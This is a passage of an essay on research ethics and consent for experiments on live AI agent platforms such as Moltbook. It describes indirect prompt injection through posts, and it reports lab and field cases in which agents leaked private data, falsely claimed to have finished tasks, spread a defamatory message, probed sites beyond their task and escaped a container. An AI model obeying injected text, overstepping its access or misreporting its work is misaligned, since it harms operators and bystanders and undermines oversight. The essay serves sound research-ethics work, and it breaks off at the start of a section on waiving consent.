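# Ethics and consent in experiments on live platforms where AI agents interact

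## Live agent platforms, the people behind them and the kinds of intervention

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting a message or fetching a web page, with little or no human approval of each step. A live agent platform is a service in real use where agents run by different people read, answer and copy one another. Researchers study these agents to learn how norms or malicious instructions spread among them, and how far people steer what they post. Some researchers only record what happens. Others add their own agents or change what the agents there can see, and so intervene in software that other people own and rely on. The ethical questions concern the operators (the people or organisations that run the agents and on whose behalf they act) and anyone the agents deal with elsewhere.

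Much of the research is about Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site where agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. People can watch, but only agents are allowed to post.

### How an agent reads and acts on Moltbook

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers. Such an agent can open the files on that machine and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). To join Moltbook at launch, an operator sent the agent one message with a link to an instruction file. The agent followed the file, opened an account and sent back a second link, which the operator used to claim the account with a public post on X (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). By October, operators also had to confirm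 an email address, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), a data analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

After that the agent can carry on without a human command for each action. OpenClaw has a timer called the heartbeat, which according to its documentation fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some logins to Anthropic's models. Each time it fires, OpenClaw sends the model a standing message to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. The operator can change the interval, limit it to certain hours or switch it off. Moltbook's instruction file adds an item to the checklist. In January that item told the agent to download a fresh page of instructions from Moltbook and follow it if four hours had passed since its last visit. By October Moltbook was recommending a visit every 30 minutes.

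When the agent visits, it fetches posts and notifications, and their text becomes part of the model's input. The model then produces a reply, a vote, a post of its own, or nothing. A language model takes in both its operator's instructions and a stranger's post as text, so a post, including an experimenter's, can work as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding commands in content that the agent will read. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that two security firms separately identified the site as a channel for such attacks. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, searched 2.6 million posts for typical wording, such as a command to ignore previous instructions, and flagged 9,247 of them, or 0.35%. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Willison saw another weakness, since whoever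 controls the site can send new instructions to every agent that follows the checklist.

What an agent reads on Moltbook may continue to affect it after the visit. By default, the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, the same conversation in which the operator asks for help with email or code. Unless the operator has chosen a fresh session for each run, text from Moltbook may still be in the model's input when the agent returns to its other work.

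### Moltbook's history and size

Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 with code that his AI assistant had written. It became famous within days for posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and the overthrow of humanity, and for an open database that let anyone take over any agent on the site. Moltbook went offline, repaired the fault and reset every agent's access key. On 10 March Meta said it was buying the site and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) quotes the company's hope for "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". According to an internal post that TechRadar cites, Meta valued a registry that ties each agent to a human owner.

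Published figures for Moltbook's size measure different things. On 1 October 2026 the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, but that total is a poor measure of use because registration was at first almost unlimited. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. On 1 October, 214,000 of the registered agents (7.3%) were verified, meaning that a person had claimed them.

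Active agents are fewer still. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Gautam and colleagues found 175,886 agents that posted at least once between 27 January and 14 April, and 28.5% of those posted exactly once. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database in early February, when the site was advertising more than 1.6 million agents, or over 90 per owner. That estimate is from the platform's first days, and the number of operators today could be quite different.

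Moltbook was still running at the start of October, but its content had changed. In a sample of posts that Exame collected through the site's public interface, ten accounts had written 52% of everything posted from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase. Posts mentioning consciousness or existence had fallen from 5.4% to 1.1%, while posts about engineering agents had risen from 15.7% to 27.6%. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, well above the published limit of one post per half hour. Meta's purchase does not obviously explain the change, because Gautam and colleagues saw no break in posting volume around 10 March, and Exame dates the sharpest shift to June. A few heavily automated accounts would probably dominate the results of a study run now, and findings from February may not carry over.

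### How much of the activity is human

Moltbook became famous because people believed its agents were acting by themselves. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li of Tsinghua University examined that belief by measuring how regularly accounts posted. An agent running on a timer, called a heartbeat, should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting an agent by hand does so irregularly. For every account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. An agent that posted exactly every four hours would score zero. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

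Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Another 46,094 accounts, 82% of all authors, had posted too rarely to classify. Li also traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. One of them, the agents' habit of writing about "my human", matched a phrase in Moltbook's instruction file.

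The security shutdown served as a check on the method. Because Moltbook had reset all the access keys, operators had to reconnect their agents, and Li expected hand-driven accounts to return on a different schedule from automated ones. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is decent evidence that the timing score picks up a real difference between accounts, but the study's details are inconsistent. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times given are almost 68 hours apart. Li also reports that regular accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to timer-driven agents coming back before people did, which is the opposite of what the six-hour figure suggests.

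An agent can also post at irregular times without a person directing it. It may run on a laptop that its owner closes at night, or it may post on only some of its visits. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts on a random half of its visits would score about 0.7 and not be classed as autonomous. The percentages are therefore rough, but they support the more modest conclusion that a researcher cannot assume an account on Moltbook is acting without a person's direction.

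Li's other main finding is that four accounts produced 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those collected for the first period, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that a single controller was running a script, but concedes that the comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts, which could also point to several operators. The four accounts' share of comments later dropped to 0.5%. Researchers who had placed a probe agent on the site that day, meaning their own agent that observes others or provokes responses, could easily have mistaken one script's activity for that of many independent agents.

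*Behind the Prompt* (2026), a study of Moltbook from March, points out that the instructions configuring each agent are hidden from outside observers, who therefore cannot check them directly.

Moltbook uses a reverse captcha, a test meant to let machines in and keep people out. But according to Exame, a person can have a program pass the test and then publish whatever the person wants.

### Four levels of intervention

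Studies of live platforms differ in how much they do to the agents and people there. Observation is the mildest form. The program that collects Gautam and colleagues' archive requests new posts every two minutes and never posts, comments or votes. Observation still raises privacy questions. The team withheld the list of which agents follow which, because clusters in it might point to the agents' operators, but the published table of agents has a column for the owner's X handle. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, used an earlier version of the same archive and wrote that it involved no personal data. That seems inconsistent with the columns listed for the April release.

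At the next level, researchers take part openly. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers interviewed people who run Moltbook agents and ended each interview by asking the person to pass four set questions to their agent and return the answers unedited. Each operator knew about the contact and could refuse it. A research account that posts on the platform under a clear label would also belong at this level, although the operators of agents that reply to it may never notice the label.

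A perturbation is a deliberate change to what agents on a platform can see or do, made to measure the response. *Good Question!* (2026) reports a well-documented precedent from a human platform, Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another. Over 121 days in 2022, researchers upvoted randomly chosen questions on the site. They meant to treat fewer than 2% of each day's new questions, though 80 out of roughly 3,600 is slightly more. Months later they deleted the voting accounts, which also removed the votes. The same clean-up would undo less on an agent platform, because deleting a post doesn't affect an agent that has already read it and acted on it.

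Deception goes further and gives others a false belief about who is speaking or what is going on. The best-known case is the covert persuasion experiment on Reddit in 2025, in which accounts posing as ordinary users posted AI-written comments. The line between deception and perturbation is not sharp. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave Reddit users small awards from two accounts, one of which looked like a bot, so the sender's apparent identity was part of the treatment. They also recorded the recipients' later threads to measure spillover, the effect of an intervention on those it was not aimed at. Even the Stack Overflow votes falsely implied that a reader had found the question useful. Reviewers should therefore ask how the people and agents who encounter any perturbation will interpret it.

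### Whose interests count

Operators have the most direct stake. Their agents may have access to their files and messages, and they pay for what the model reads and writes. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a single heartbeat with full conversation history uses around 100,000 tokens, so an experiment that sets agents talking at length can spend the operators' money. The platform also has an interest in a working service and accurate activity figures, and its terms limit what researchers may do there.

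A study can also affect bystanders, who are neither operators nor researchers. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) stresses that the agents also work outside the platform as personal assistants and coding tools. Willison mentions one OpenClaw agent that bargained by email with several car dealers on its owner's behalf. If a researcher's post on Moltbook changed how such an agent negotiates, the change would affect dealers who had never heard of the platform. On some views, the agents themselves are a fourth party with interests that a study could harm, but whether present systems have interests is an open question.

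Research rules protect human subjects, meaning living people whom a study intervenes or interacts with, or whose identifiable information it uses. Agents are not human subjects, and on that ground Gautam and colleagues concluded that their archive needed no approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a committee that reviews research on people. They also acknowledged that operators may not have expected or agreed to have their agents' output archived. The conclusion is defensible for a passive record of public posts, apart from the problem of the owners' handles. It is weaker when researchers intervene. A question put to an agent may reach a person who dictates the answer, and an altered post may change the behaviour of a program that can read somebody's mail. Researchers usually cannot tell from the platform alone whether either has happened.

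## Deciding whether the question needs a live intervention

Researchers on a live platform usually cannot tell whom an intervention reaches, so they should first ask whether a less invasive method would answer their question. The options, from least to most invasive, are existing records, natural experiments, simulations, a closed laboratory, a live community that has agreed to take part, and a live platform whose users have not agreed. More invasive methods are usually more realistic and expose more people to the study's effects, but they don't always produce better evidence.

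### Records and events that already exist

Gautam and colleagues' Moltbook archive is one source of existing data. Another is the AI Village, a project in which a group of agents, each with its own internet-connected computer, pursue goals together, such as organising a park clean-up. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith offers researchers more than a year of its records. The dataset holds about 233,000 logged events and 123,000 chat messages, and unlike Moltbook's public posts, it covers what the agents did on their computers as well as what they wrote. But a single project runs all the AI Village agents, so researchers can learn little from its logs about how agents belonging to strangers treat one another.

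Records can show how often and in what order things happen, but they are weaker evidence of what caused them. If two agents start using the same phrase, one may have copied the other, or both may have taken it from the same instruction file, as seems to have happened with "my human" on Moltbook. A researcher who sees the posts but not what each agent read often cannot tell which.

Natural experiments can help identify causes without disturbing anyone. Researchers compare behaviour before and after a change on the platform that they did not bring about, as Li did with Moltbook's security shutdown. The cut in Moltbook's recommended interval between visits might provide another natural experiment. If phrases spread faster afterwards, more frequent visits could be the reason. But researchers can't choose the event, and other changes usually happen around the same time. For example, a few heavily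 automated accounts may have taken over the site in the same months that the visiting interval fell. The shutdown had a different problem, because it hit every account at once and left no unaffected group for comparison.

### Simulation and replay

In a simulation, researchers replace the platform and its users with software. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of running experiments on social media. It rates simulation high for control and scale but low for realism, because a simulation's results depend on assumptions about how users behave.

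The gap between a simulation and a live platform is probably narrower for agents than for people. A researcher who wants to imitate a Moltbook agent can install OpenClaw, connect it to a commonly used model and run a hundred copies. The researcher can also run the same population twice with one post changed, which no live platform allows. But the copies will lack the private instructions that real operators have written, the notes their agents have built up over months, and the operators themselves, who sometimes step in and dictate a reply.

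Replaying a recorded feed is an easy way to recover some of the realism. The researcher shows an agent real posts from a live site inside a closed copy, as the security firm Zenity did, and can add or alter posts without anyone else seeing them. This works well for studying how one agent reacts to what it reads. It cannot show how the rest of the platform would have responded, because whoever wrote the recorded posts cannot reply.

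### A closed laboratory

In a closed laboratory, agents use real tools on machines that the researchers control, among people who know about the study. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran such a study in February 2026 and reported it in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They put OpenClaw agents on isolated servers and gave them email accounts, file storage and access to private Discord servers. The paper describes six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents, and the team wrote up eleven case studies of what went wrong.

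The agents were generally too ready to serve whoever was talking to them. One gave a person who was not its owner a list of 124 emails. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number that the team had planted in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for about an hour. One agent, unprompted, sent another a link to rules that an attacker could edit. Agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Some attacks failed. For example, the agents would not forge an email's sender, and one refused to broadcast a malicious message to other agents.

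Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can occur, and did not try to estimate how often. One clear example is enough to show that, so a laboratory was the right place for the study. Researchers who only want to know whether a failure is possible do not need a live platform.

The isolated set-up lacked most of what makes a platform like Moltbook distinctive. The six agents shared two Discord servers, and many of the people who spoke to them were looking for faults. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their timers to work alone. The agents also had wider permissions than OpenClaw gives by default, and untrusted people could message them, which OpenClaw advises against. The case studies therefore can't show how often an ordinary operator's agent would fail, or whether bad habits pass between agents that strangers have set up for different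 purposes.

The laboratory wasn't fully closed, either. One agent, Ash, posted an account of its first week on Moltbook and named six researchers who had not agreed to it. After another of Ash's posts, acquaintances outside the lab told the team that somebody else's agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. After the two weeks were over, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told the agent to spread a made-up, defamatory warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed it to its full mailing list and other people. It didn't post the warning on Moltbook only because its account was temporarily suspended. An experiment like this becomes a live intervention as soon as an agent can send messages outside the lab.

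### Containing agents without polluting the web

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when an ordinary error, such as a missing web page, blocks a harmless task. The team had to decide how much of the internet their agents could reach. During a trial run, an agent could not find a text file on a researcher's website. It wrote a program to guess other addresses on the site, then went through the researcher's public code on GitHub and read every text file there. One of the files was a safety test that included requests for bioweapon instructions. The OpenAI account behind the agent was soon blocked, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

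For the main study, the team ran agents in containers, which are walled-off software environments. They copied the personal web pages of ten conference authors into the containers so that malfunctioning agents would not bombard the real sites. They lacked the resources to copy the rest of the internet, so they left it reachable. Agents looking for a missing file tend to search for its owner on sites such as GitHub and LinkedIn. The team could have planted invented people there, but they did not want to pollute the public internet with synthetic profiles. They relied on the authors' existing profiles and removed identifying details from everything they published.

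The decision spared other users of those sites from false information that might have outlasted the study, but it also made real people the targets of agents that were behaving badly. In 64.9% of the 2,000 runs with a simulated error, an agent took an action that the team rated as medium or high severity, and in some runs the agent found a person's contact details. The emailing tool only simulated sending, and an audit of outgoing connections, requested by peer reviewers, found no unauthorised contact with outsiders.

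One agent in a small pilot worked out that something was blocking a website and found another way out of its container, so researchers shouldn't assume that an agent will respect a barrier it can get around. Jha and colleagues have since released their code with outgoing connections switched off and their own websites as the targets. This is a better starting point for other laboratories than their original setup.

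### A live community that has agreed

It is hard to reproduce in a laboratory many agents working for many people with their own aims. Edge Esmeralda, a month-long "popup village" in Healdsburg, California, tried to study this with residents' agreement from 30 May to 27 June 2026. In their plan, the organisers expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 there at any one time (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). They argued that simulations leave out the consequences of an agent's decisions, whereas villagers would know one another, share meals and have to live with the results.

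At Edge Esmeralda, anyone staying for more than a day could claim a personal agent, and nobody got one without asking. A resident signed in with a one-time code, created a private bot on the messaging service Telegram and approved a pairing code. Edge Esmeralda's slides for the introductory session, *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), called the project a research experiment and directed residents to its consent, privacy and terms pages. They said residents could leave at any time and warned them not to give an agent passwords or health details. According to the slides, agents would ask before sharing a resident's profile or interests with the village and before taking actions such as booking an event.

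This is a reasonably strong form of consent, since residents had to take several deliberate steps and had heard about the main risks. But it covered only those who joined, and even a consenting community can have bystanders. The slides promised that agents would summarise the village's main Telegram chat, so a resident who declined an agent could still have appeared in what other people's agents read.

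The organisers published results in July in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026), a post for the Cosmos Institute, which helped run the experiment. The post reports 239 agents and 4,866 recorded messages from residents to them. A matching service let agents negotiate introductions before involving their owners. It found 9,688 possible connections, proposed 572 to residents and recorded 147 that led to a conversation. Agents also wrote 469 posts on a forum that a resident had built. In a separate project, 82 AI personas based on residents divided $10,000 of community money among 35 proposals.

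Several things went wrong:

- The system for creating agents buckled when dozens of people signed up at once.
- One agent invented details about its owner.
- Agents serving different residents used up the credits for AI models that they all shared.
- The community money was allocated before the people whom the personas represented had confirmed the decision.
- Some residents received more promising introductions than they had time for.

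Each agent was doing its job, and the shortage of credits came from all of them doing so together. Researchers testing agents one at a time would have missed it, but they didn't need to experiment on a platform without consent to find it.

The village is weaker evidence about cause and effect. Edge Esmeralda had predicted that residents with active agents would make more new acquaintances than residents with idle agents, and had planned surveys at the start and end. The July results count introductions without making that comparison, so they don't show how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway. The residents were also unusual in that many build software for fun, and those who didn't bring their own agent all received the same program. Moltbook's operators are probably more varied, and some are hostile. Kosters and colleagues want to use the next village to compare activities led by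 people, activities led by agents with human confirmation, and a mixture of the two.

### What a live platform adds

Condom-Tibau and colleagues rated the seven approaches on nine properties. Realism, control over what participants encounter, and independence from the platform's permission matter most here. Only three approaches scored high on realism.

| Approach | Realism | Control | Independence |
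|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers use ordinary accounts on a closed platform | High | Low | Medium |
| The platform runs the experiment itself | High | High | Low |
| Researchers modify parts of an open platform | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgement and apply to social media for people, but an unannounced experiment on Moltbook closely resembles the approach in the first row. Researchers can post, comment and vote there, but they can't decide which agents will see the result. Condom-Tibau and colleagues also rated this approach low on compliance with ethical and legal standards, and on isolation, meaning how well a study keeps its treatment from reaching the comparison group. The most invasive option therefore shows realistic behaviour but often makes it hard to tell what caused it.

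Their preferred alternative uses open platforms such as Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own versions of its app and feeds. In their example, volunteers install a modified app that adds warning labels to misinformation. When a volunteer reposts a false story, the app only appears to share it. The app also hides volunteers' new posts from everyone outside the study, so the experiment doesn't involve people who never agreed to take part.

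Researchers may be able to do something similar with agents by working with volunteer operators. These operators could let researchers alter the posts their agents fetch from Moltbook and hold back whatever the agents write in response. The agents would keep their real instructions, memory and owners, and no agent outside the study would read an altered post. Such a study would be more realistic than a laboratory experiment, although it could not show whether an effect spreads beyond the volunteers' agents.

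### The case for live work and the reply

The main argument for experimenting on a live platform is that some behaviour may appear only among agents that strangers have set up independently. Nobody in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory planned for an outside agent to keep a list of arrests, and they probably wouldn't have invented such an agent for a simulation. Operators who volunteer for a study may also behave differently because they know about it, for example by watching their agents more closely or limiting what the agents can do. Condom-Tibau and colleagues count avoiding this effect as an advantage of unannounced experiments.

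Less invasive methods can still answer many of these questions. People outside the lab noticed the list of arrests without running an experiment, and researchers can look for other surprises this way. They can replay a feed to a volunteer's agent to learn whether it obeys instructions hidden in a post. They can also observe a group of volunteers' agents to learn whether a habit passes from one to another.

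Live results can also be hard to interpret, because a researcher on Moltbook can't be sure who or what wrote a reply, whereas a researcher working with volunteers can ask them.

The argument for using volunteers instead of a live intervention is least convincing when the question is about a platform's whole population. A sample of volunteers cannot show exactly what share of the agents now on Moltbook would act on a certain kind of post, because careless operators may be the least likely to sign up. It also cannot show how far the post would spread among agents with unknown settings.

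Before designing a live intervention, researchers should name a measurable result that only the live platform could give, explain why each milder method would miss it, and say what decision depends on it. "How agents react to unusual posts" is too vague to meet this standard. "Whether a post can make an OpenClaw agent open a link" is specific, but a laboratory experiment can answer it quickly. "What share of the agents active on Moltbook this month would open a harmless link from a stranger" might meet the standard, because the answer depends on operators who would never volunteer. Even then, it makes sense to try volunteers first. If a fifth of the volunteers' agents open the link, that is reason enough to warn operators, and a more exact figure from the live platform may not change what anyone does.

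## Working out who is affected and whose consent is needed

Once a researcher has decided that a question needs a live platform, the next step is to work out whom the study will affect and what to ask them. American rules start from a definition of the human subject that regulators wrote for biomedical and behavioural research, which is awkward to apply to people whose software talks to strangers without their involvement.

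### When an operator is a human subject

US federal departments share a policy on research with people, known as the Common Rule. According to the government's online edition, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), it applies to research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own experiment on Moltbook may therefore fall outside it. The rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction with that person, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates.

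The phrase "about whom" excludes people who only provide information about something else. A researcher who phones a shop to ask for its opening hours talks to a person but learns only about the shop. Similarly, someone who counts how often agents repeat a phrase learns mostly about programs.

An agent's behaviour can reveal something about its operator. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a Moltbook agent as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor", because the operator's configuration files shape what it believes, how it writes and which topics it takes up. A study might measure what share of agents would open a harmless link from a stranger. The result depends partly on how carefully people have set up their agents, so the study collects information about those people even if it records only clicks.

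**Interaction** includes any communication between the researcher and the subject. When a probe agent asks another agent a question, the researcher is communicating with software if that agent's model writes the answer unaided, but with a person if its operator reads the question and dictates the answer. More than half of the accounts that Ning Li could classify had posting times suggesting human influence, so a researcher who questions a few hundred Moltbook agents will probably get some answers from people.

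**Intervention** covers physical procedures and "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. The definition's only example is drawing blood, which is little help in deciding whether changing what an agent reads manipulates its operator's environment.

There is a good case that changing what an agent reads on Moltbook counts as an intervention on its operator. The text can carry over into the agent's work on the operator's email or code, so a researcher who changes it is changing a tool that somebody is about to use. *The Menlo Report* (2012), a set of ethical guidelines for computer security research, supports this reading. It says an intervention could include manipulating people's computing devices or the automated appliances in their homes.

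Moltbook's feed is public and changes constantly, and every agent that posts there alters what the others read. If any change to a public page counted as manipulating the environment of everyone whose software fetches it, a blog post written for a study could turn thousands of strangers into subjects, most of whom would never notice a difference.

It is reasonable to decide whether an operator is a subject by considering what the altered text is likely to do. A single vote or a bland comment gives little reason to call the operator a subject. A post designed to make agents open a link, save a note to memory or describe their owners acts on the operator's own equipment, and reviewers should treat it as an intervention. If researchers don't know whether a post will affect an agent's other work, it is safer to assume that it might.

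**Identifiable private information** has to be both identifiable and private. Under the Common Rule, information is identifiable if the researcher can readily find out who it is about. This condition is easy to meet on Moltbook. In the data behind *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, 176,572 of 181,946 agents (97%) displayed the X handle of the person who had claimed them.

Privacy is harder to judge. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view. An ordinary Moltbook post meets neither test. But an agent may publish something its operator told it in confidence, such as a medical appointment the operator wanted a reminder about. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), a study of Moltbook agents, found posts about "my human" and discussions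 of what agents should know or expose.

The Common Rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is already public. That exemption fits poorly when the researcher's own question prompted the disclosure, because the information was not public before the study.

A researcher can also generate private information from public data. Li used the gaps between posts to detect automation. Matching those gaps with an X handle might show when a named person sleeps.

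### What agent studies have concluded

Most published studies of Moltbook have addressed these questions in a paragraph or two. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents. They reasoned that people are only passive observers on Moltbook, and concluded that "standard human subjects research protections do not directly apply". They also wrote that their data contained no personally identifiable information about people.

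The second claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which lists owner information from X for 52,344 agents (35.3%). One of its ten source datasets also includes owners' biographies and follower counts. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that agents were linked to X accounts and said they did not analyse or report anything that would identify an owner. This sensible precaution would have been unnecessary if the data contained nothing about people.

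Gautam and colleagues also decided that they needed no board approval, but they acknowledged more openly that operators might not have consented. They compared their work to archiving public social-media posts, which is common practice. They left the agents' text unchanged, including any mentions of operators or public figures. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* makes the argument most briefly, saying that agent identities correspond to "artificial entities rather than individuals".

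All three teams analysed existing text, and the Common Rule places few requirements on research that uses existing public material. But if a team starts by analysing an archive and later decides to study operators, the Common Rule requires an ethics board to review the change before the team makes it.

### The Menlo Report's wider question

A study with no human subjects can still hurt someone. Security researchers ran into this problem early because they experimented on systems such as botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose owners they never meet. The US Department of Homeland Security funded a working group on the subject, and David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally led the writing of its report.

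The group proposed that reviewers ask whether research has "human-harming potential", not only whether it involves human subjects. Its examples were avatars in virtual worlds, malicious software on infected machines, medical implants and the controllers of critical infrastructure. An OpenClaw agent with access to someone's mailbox would fit easily on that list.

To apply the test, researchers list everyone with a stake in the system and ask how the study could harm each of them. The list in *The Menlo Report* includes the platform's owners, people who are not subjects, and malicious actors who might exploit the results. Suppose a probe agent asks other agents to describe a problem their operators are dealing with, and one replies that its operator is in a dispute with a landlord. The operator has lost some privacy. The landlord, who may never have heard of Moltbook, now faces a public accusation.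 A fraudster who reads the thread learns what kind of fake legal letter the operator might believe. A board that looked only for human subjects might consider the operator but miss the landlord and the fraudster.

The difference matters most when a board decides that a study has no human subjects. The Common Rule then requires neither consent nor a check that the conditions for waiving it are met. A study with subjects and a waiver can therefore face closer scrutiny than a riskier study that has no subjects as the rule defines them. Researchers can close this gap by doing the wider analysis even when no board asks for it.

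The Menlo approach also has weaknesses. It is guidance with no means of enforcement, and almost any post could harm somebody. The working group recognised this and warned that trying to avert every risk can have "a chilling effect on beneficial research". It left researchers and boards to judge how much risk is too much.

### Who can consent, and to what

The operator's consent matters most because the operator has the most at stake. It covers the use of the operator's agent and the information the study records about the operator. The Common Rule requires researchers to explain the study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks, how they will protect confidentiality, whom to contact, and the right to refuse or leave. Where appropriate, they must also mention any extra costs to the subject, which on an agent platform means estimating the tokens the study will use. A reasonable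 person would also want to know whether the researchers' posts could affect what the agent does with email or files.

Operators can't consent for the people who write to them or for a colleague who shares the same agent. The Menlo Report stresses that consent to one study doesn't cover a different one. Consent also covers only the agents an operator volunteers, not any others they run.

**The platform** can give researchers permission to use its service. The Menlo working group suggested that a provider might also act as a proxy for its customers where asking each of them is impracticable, and that terms of service could count as evidence of what users had authorised. Under the Common Rule, however, anyone who consents on another person's behalf needs authority under the applicable law. Where no law addresses the matter, the researchers' institution must have a policy that recognises the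 representative as able to consent for that person outside research. Moltbook's terms probably do not give Meta the authority to consent for operators. Meta also has commercial reasons to welcome some studies and refuse others, so its agreement is weak evidence of what operators would want.

Moderators can tell researchers whether a study fits a community's rules and what harm it might do there, but they cannot consent for the members. *The Menlo Report* states that one person's consent does not imply the consent of others in the same group. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyzes the comments from the covert 2025 persuasion experiment on Reddit, argues that rules built around individual consent may overlook harm to a community's shared norms. It suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting communities.

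Consultation is harder on Moltbook, where the researcher may have to find the operator behind the account that runs a submolt. A study may also affect submolts other than the one that approved it. Feng and colleagues found posts from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with such schemes. In another 60 of the 160, agents discussed the scheme although none of its posts had appeared there.

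Bystanders usually can't consent because the researcher doesn't know who they are, so the study's design has to protect them. Researchers can avoid asking agents for stories about other people, remove names before storing replies, and rule out any task that involves sending email or buying something. If the study needs agents to contact outsiders, those people become part of the study, and researchers should get their consent first.

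**The agent** can't give consent, though it may well answer "yes" if a researcher asks it to take part. Under the Common Rule, only the subject or a legally authorised representative can consent. A representative must be a person or body with legal authority to act for the subject, which a program doesn't have. The agent's answer is also poor evidence of what its operator wants. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested were often too willing to do what strangers asked, and an operator may never see the exchange.

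An operator could give an agent a standing instruction to accept certain studies. The consent would then come from the operator, and it would count only if the operator knew enough about those studies when writing the instruction. The Common Rule allows people to give broad consent in advance only for the storage and reuse of their identifiable information or biological samples, not for new interventions.

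A refusal is different. Researchers lose little by respecting an agent's "no", which may reflect an instruction from its operator.

Informed consent requires telling people that they are part of a research project and giving them a chance to think about it. Joining Moltbook involved neither for any particular study. Anyone who connects an agent to the platform does know that strangers will write to it, and a researcher's question is likely to be gentler than much of what the agent reads there. These are fair reasons to treat joining as agreement to an ordinary comment from a clearly labelled account, but they are less convincing when researchers choose whom to treat, give different agents different posts and record the results.

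### Opt-ins and notices

The most dependable arrangement is for operators to sign up. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. The operator reads a short page written for people, which explains what the agent will see and what the researchers will record.
2. The operator posts a code from the X account that claimed the agent, to prove that they control it.
3. The operator sets a spending limit and an end date, and chooses a fresh session for each Moltbook visit so that study material stays out of other work.
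4. The researchers provide a simple way to leave and to have the data deleted.

An ethics board can drop the requirement for a signed form if the risk is minimal and the procedures would not normally need written consent. In that case an electronic confirmation would be enough.

Asking for consent distorts the results less here than it might in a study of people, because the operator gives the consent and the agent receives the treatment. An operator can agree that some of the posts their agent reads this month will come from researchers, and the agent won't know as long as the operator keeps the study out of the conversation it uses on Moltbook. Some operators will still watch their agents more closely than usual, but researchers lose much of the scientific reason for keeping the study secret from operators.

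Operators can be hard to reach. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* sought to invite the operators of about 1,500 agents to a survey and interviews. The researchers found an email address for only 72 of the agents. They could reach the operators of another 1,180 only by direct message on X, and had no way to contact the operators of 256 (17%). They collected public profile details from X, but no posts, and used the details only for the invitations. The Common Rule lets an institutional review board approve this kind of collection for recruitment without prior consent.

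Researchers who take part openly can also post notices that both agents and people can read. In the account's profile, they might name the university it belongs to, explain that it asks questions to study how agents answer, and link to a page where operators can find details and opt out. Each post can include a sentence repeating that the account belongs to the university.

Such a notice should contain statements and no commands. Even a well-meant instruction such as "Tell your owner about this study" works like prompt injection, because it comes from a stranger in text that the agent was only meant to read. A carefully configured agent should ignore it. Obeying it teaches an agent nothing useful about which strangers to trust, and attackers could copy the wording. Researchers can test a draft notice in a closed laboratory to see whether agents mention it to their operators unprompted. If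 agents rarely do, the notice will reach only the operators who happen to look, and researchers can't treat silence from the rest as agreement.

Operators could also state in their agents' profiles that they do not want experiments. Researchers should respect such a statement, but its absence would mean very little, since only 38.7% of agents in the data that Feng and colleagues compiled had any profile description. A platform setting would work better. Operators must complete the claiming process to get a verified agent, so Moltbook could ask them there whether researchers may include the agent in experiments, with "no" as the default.

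### When a board may waive consent

A board can waive consent for a study that meets five conditions. The Common Rule had four of them when the Menlo working group wrote in 2012, and has since gained a fifth, about identifiable data.

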